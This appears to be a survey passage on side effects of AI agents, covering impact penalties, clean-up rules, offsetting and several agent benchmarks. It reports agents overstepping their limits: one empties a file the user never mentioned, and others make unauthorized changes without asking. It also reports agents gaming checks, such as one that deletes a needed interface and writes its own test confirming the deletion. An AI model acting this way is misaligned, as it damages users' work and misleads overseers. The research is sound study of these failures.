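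Attainable utility preservation gives the same result for a simpler reason. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, and closing the door cannot have a lower one, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door once it is open. This holds for every non-negative penalty with a stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses this baseline, with a penalty based on the average loss in value.

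These results follow from the measures' purpose, which is to protect the ability to do things. An open door that anyone can close hardly limits what anyone can do. As with goal-preserving plans, a designer who wants the door shut has to specify that, and a clean-up rule is a direct way to do so. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest giving some states more weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, but the weights would have to single out the door.

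Impact measures handle damage that nobody listed better than clean-up rules do. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested their future-task bonus in small gridworlds. An ordinary learning agent broke a vase on the shortest path to its goal and pushed boxes into places where they got stuck. An agent with the exact bonus avoided these side effects in three of the four test worlds, without any rule about vases or boxes. In the fourth, a puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory. A neural-network approximation reduced the number of side effects there from 3 to about 1 per run.

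### Undoing too much

An impact penalty can also make an agent undo what it was supposed to do. In one of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a vase towards an edge, where it will fall and break. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so under the inaction baseline an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Agents with a discounted reachability penalty learned to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which avoids further penalties.

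Researchers call this offsetting. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), gives a more extreme example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as it saved, to keep its overall impact low. (TurnTrout is the online name of Alexander Turner, who also worked on attainable utility preservation.)

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting because the agent is penalized only once for each change and cannot recover the penalty by undoing the change. But this also removes the agent's reason to undo any change, including closing a door it has opened. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) point out that the agent should reverse changes that were only a means to its goal and keep those that were part of the goal.

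A clean-up rule can fail in the same way. Suppose it requires the agent to put back any object it moves. If the goal is only to take the vase off the belt at some point, the agent can satisfy both the goal and the rule by lifting the vase and returning it, after which the belt carries it over the edge. The penalty gives the agent a reason to return the vase, whereas the rule leaves it no other way to finish. If the goal requires the vase to be off the belt at the end, restore makes an exception, but the finish rule does not. The agent could then never both reach its goal and be free to stop.

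A rule that protects the vase's condition instead of its position avoids the problem, because its reference state is a real earlier state in which the vase was whole, whereas the inaction baseline is an imagined state in which the vase is broken.

A clean-up rule that exempts the goal can still make the agent reverse effects that the user hoped for but did not mention. TurnTrout quotes an example from Jessica Taylor and colleagues about an agent that builds a house for a homeless family. The agent should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, but everyone wants the new house to improve the family's circumstances. If the goal is only that the house exists, a rule to restore every other fact would require the agent to undo this improvement, while a rule that covers only doors would not. The more facts a rule covers, the more likely it is to include one the user wanted to change.

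Krakovna and her colleagues recommend rewarding every state in which the task is complete, such as every state with an intact vase, so that an agent loses reward if it later breaks the vase. They think this is reasonable to ask of the designer, who has to specify what the agent should do anyway. With clean-up rules, the designer can add the wanted effects to the goal.

### Preventing other people's changes

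TurnTrout calls an agent clingy if it stops people, as well as itself, from causing certain effects. In another of the 2018 tests, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the eaten sushi counts as a loss of reachability, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. The future-task bonus without a baseline had the same effect in 2020, because some possible future tasks involved the sushi.

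The closed-door ban and the end-state rule can also make an agent clingy, because both depend on the state of the door no matter who opens it. If the agent has a key, the surest way to satisfy either rule is to lock its colleagues out. The finish rule avoids this because a colleague's change resets the reference state.

The inaction baselines also avoid it, but they require the agent to know what would have happened if it had done nothing. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will come in and knock over a vase. The agent should not stop a visitor who would do this, but should otherwise keep the vase intact. It therefore has to compare its actions with what this particular visitor would have done, not with an average over all possible visits. Krakovna and her colleagues do not know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

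Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The finish rule needs only a record of who changed the door, not a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

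An agent can exploit this record, though. If it asks a colleague to open the door, walks through and finishes, it has no obligation to close the door because it didn't open it. TurnTrout describes a series of ways to cause a forest fire, from lighting it to persuading somebody else to light it to setting off a long chain of events that ends in a fire. He finds no obvious point in the series where responsibility stops. The finish rule is easy to check because it counts only the most direct case, where the agent acts itself.

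### Consequences that outlast the repair

If a cat runs out while the door is open, the agent can satisfy the finish rule by closing the door and declaring itself done, even though this leaves the cat shut outside. A similar rule for the cat's location would not help, because the cat moved by itself and the rule would treat this as an outside change.

Krakovna and colleagues gave a close parallel in 2020. An agent leaves a house to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. In the inaction baseline the vase stays whole, so the agent has a reason to close the door on its way out. The stepwise baseline gives it no such reason, even with a forecast of delayed effects. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase as soon as it opens the door, because the vase will break if it then does nothing, and closing the door does not remove that penalty.

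In this example, the inaction baseline works better than the finish rule. The agent needs a model that predicts what the wind will do, but the designer does not have to write a rule about vases. With temporal rules, she has to think of the danger herself. A deadline reduces the time in which the cat can escape, but a single step may be long enough. To rule out an escape at the moment of opening, she can add a conditional ban,

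G(iOpen → Y ¬catNear),

which lets the agent open the door only if the cat was not near it in the previous state.

### Changes that no one can reverse

An agent cannot undo breaking a vase, so the designer has to either ban the breakage or decide how much the agent may break to do its task. A ban works for the vase, but it fails when the task itself requires breaking something. In a 2018 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to make an omelette. If the agent had to keep the starting state reachable, it could not break any eggs, however much the user wanted an omelette.

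Another option is to penalize the agent for making the starting state unreachable, but breaking the first egg would already trigger the full penalty. The agent would then have no further reason not to set the kitchen on fire, a problem described in the 2020 paper. Relative reachability avoids this because burning the kitchen makes far more states unreachable than breaking a few eggs does.

The weight β then determines how much damage is acceptable in completing the task. In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried several values for each learning agent and chose the highest one that still let it complete its task. This requires trial runs, which are risky if the damage is real. The same weight also applies to eggs, vases and kitchens. A designer who writes rules can ban broken vases, allow broken eggs and set a penalty for anything in between, but only for the things she has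 thought of.

### Facts without a symbol

The main objection to clean-up rules is that somebody has to list the facts that the agent must restore. A rule can protect only facts that the agent's model represents. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022), Klassen, McIlraith and Muise describe several ways in which the list can be incomplete:

- The designer does not realize that the side effect could happen.
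- She misunderstands what a fluent refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- She does not know that the model has a suitable fluent.
- The model has no fluent for the side effect.

They expect these problems to become more common as planners use models learned from data. Unlike someone who builds a model by hand, a person who gives goals to a learned model may never have had to think about what it contains.

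Whether an agent satisfies a clean-up rule depends on how the designer defines the rule's fluents. For example, if "open" means wide enough for the agent to walk through, the agent can leave a hand-wide gap and satisfy every rule about the door, even though heat or a cat can still get out. The designer could require the door to be latched, but she would then need a fluent for the latch and a sensor to detect its state.

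TurnTrout's own proposal had the same limitation. Under his method, called whitelisting, the agent sorts objects into classes and receives a penalty for any change of class not on a list of permitted changes. An agent could erase a hard drive with a magnet without penalty, because the drive would still be classed as a hard drive. The classes might also change as the agent learns. If it came to regard a tiled floor as a collection of separate tiles, removing one might no longer count as breaking the floor.

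General impact measures do not need a list, but they still depend on how the model describes the world. If the model does not distinguish a whole vase from a broken one, breaking the vase makes no state unreachable. Too much detail is also a problem. TurnTrout notes that the world may never return to exactly the same physical configuration, so a measure that recorded every particle would treat all actions as irreversible. Somebody has to choose a level of description for both clean-up rules and impact penalties.

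### Restoring everything by default

A designer can avoid having to foresee particular side effects by protecting every fluent in the model unless the goal requires it to change. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise see this as a possible advantage of learned models, which may have large vocabularies that include facts the user never considered. Fluent-preserving plans apply the same idea, though they do not always leave other agents better off.

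The approach suits software better than households, because every file has a name and a program can compare all files before and after a run. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where such a comparison would help. A user asks an agent to append one file to another so that rerunning the script does not append the text twice. The agent meets this requirement by emptying the source file, which the user never asked it to change.

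In a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, coding agents including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed 95% of tasks on average, but only 37% without causing the harm that the benchmark checks for. The results show that stronger agents repeat many of the mistakes of weaker ones, and that completing a task is poor evidence that an agent avoided harm. These rates do not show how often agents cause harm in ordinary work, because the benchmark includes only tasks on which an earlier agent had already caused harm.

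Even for files, the designer needs exceptions. *SWE-Residual* (2026) starts coding agents from the states earlier agents left behind. To decide whether an earlier agent had changed anything that matters, the researchers first had to exclude caches, logs and build output. A comparison of files also misses effects outside the computer, such as an email the agent sent.

Agents do not reliably clean up after a repair. *InfraBench* (2026) tests agents that repair computer infrastructure. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of the clean-up checks. All of the clean-up checks came from two tasks. In one of them, the agents almost always left a marker for an incident they had already resolved.

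A broad instruction to clean up can also cause damage. In *RepoClean* (2026), coding agents had to remove code that a project no longer needed. All seven models broke working parts of projects, in a total of 115 runs. One agent deleted an interface that the program still needed, then wrote and passed its own test confirming that the interface was gone. An agent that restores everything by default would need an independent check that it has restored the right things.

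### Asking people

The agent can also ask which changes are acceptable. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise point to a planner by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) that asks users which features of the world it may change. It can ask only about features in its model. They also mention a method by Nguyen and colleagues (2012) that offers the user several different plans. A user who knows that one route leads past a sleeping baby can choose another, even if the model has no fluent for babies. But she has to examine the plans, and may not have time to do so for every task.

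Current language-model agents often make changes without asking the user first when they should. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Like a ban, its measure counts every unauthorized change, even if the agent later reverses it. Such changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal.

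Some of the requests were ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the user's description. The instructions told the models to ask in such cases, but in 38.8% of these runs they changed something without asking. Telling three of the models to follow a stricter confirmation policy reduced unauthorized changes by 52% to 71%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed by 13 to 17 percentage points. Part of this loss may occur because the benchmark does not simulate a full conversation after the agent asks a question.

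People's answers can also differ. When three annotators judged a sample of the changes, they had a clear majority on 78, and that majority agreed with the benchmark on 72 of them. On some others, they had no majority. A designer who relies on users' answers may therefore get different clean-up rules from different users.

### Learning the rules

An agent could also learn which changes people accept, and TurnTrout suggested building a whitelist from videos of such changes. In 100 random gridworlds, an agent with a whitelist reached every goal without breaking anything, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. He also proposed letting the agent ask people to extend the list when it blocks many otherwise good plans.

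A whitelist cannot express a clean-up obligation because it applies to each change separately. If it permits a closed door to become open, the agent may open the door and leave it open. If the whitelist does not also permit the reverse change, the agent is penalized for closing the door. To learn a clean-up rule, the agent would need examples of whole traces, including some where somebody opened a door and failed to close it.

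Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed that an agent infer people's preferences from the state in which it finds the world, assuming that people have already arranged it to suit themselves. For instance, a closed door in a cold building suggests that people want it shut. Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to make agents interfere with changes other people make, because it uses the starting state as its baseline.

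Language models might also supply the rules as well as translate them, using a method like the one behind *VeriHarm-Bench*. In that method, one model observes how an agent carries out a task, alters the task slightly and writes a program that tests for a specific harm. If the agent does not cause that harm, the model can revise the task and the test, for up to five attempts in all. Other models then judge whether the test detects a real and unintended harm.

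A designer could adapt this procedure to find clean-up rules before she deploys an agent. She would let the agent work in a copy of its environment, have a model write a check for each questionable change, and then decide which checks to keep. Chen and colleagues' checks examine only the final state, so they correspond to end-state rules. The model would have to write checks on the whole trace to detect a door that stood open for most of the run.
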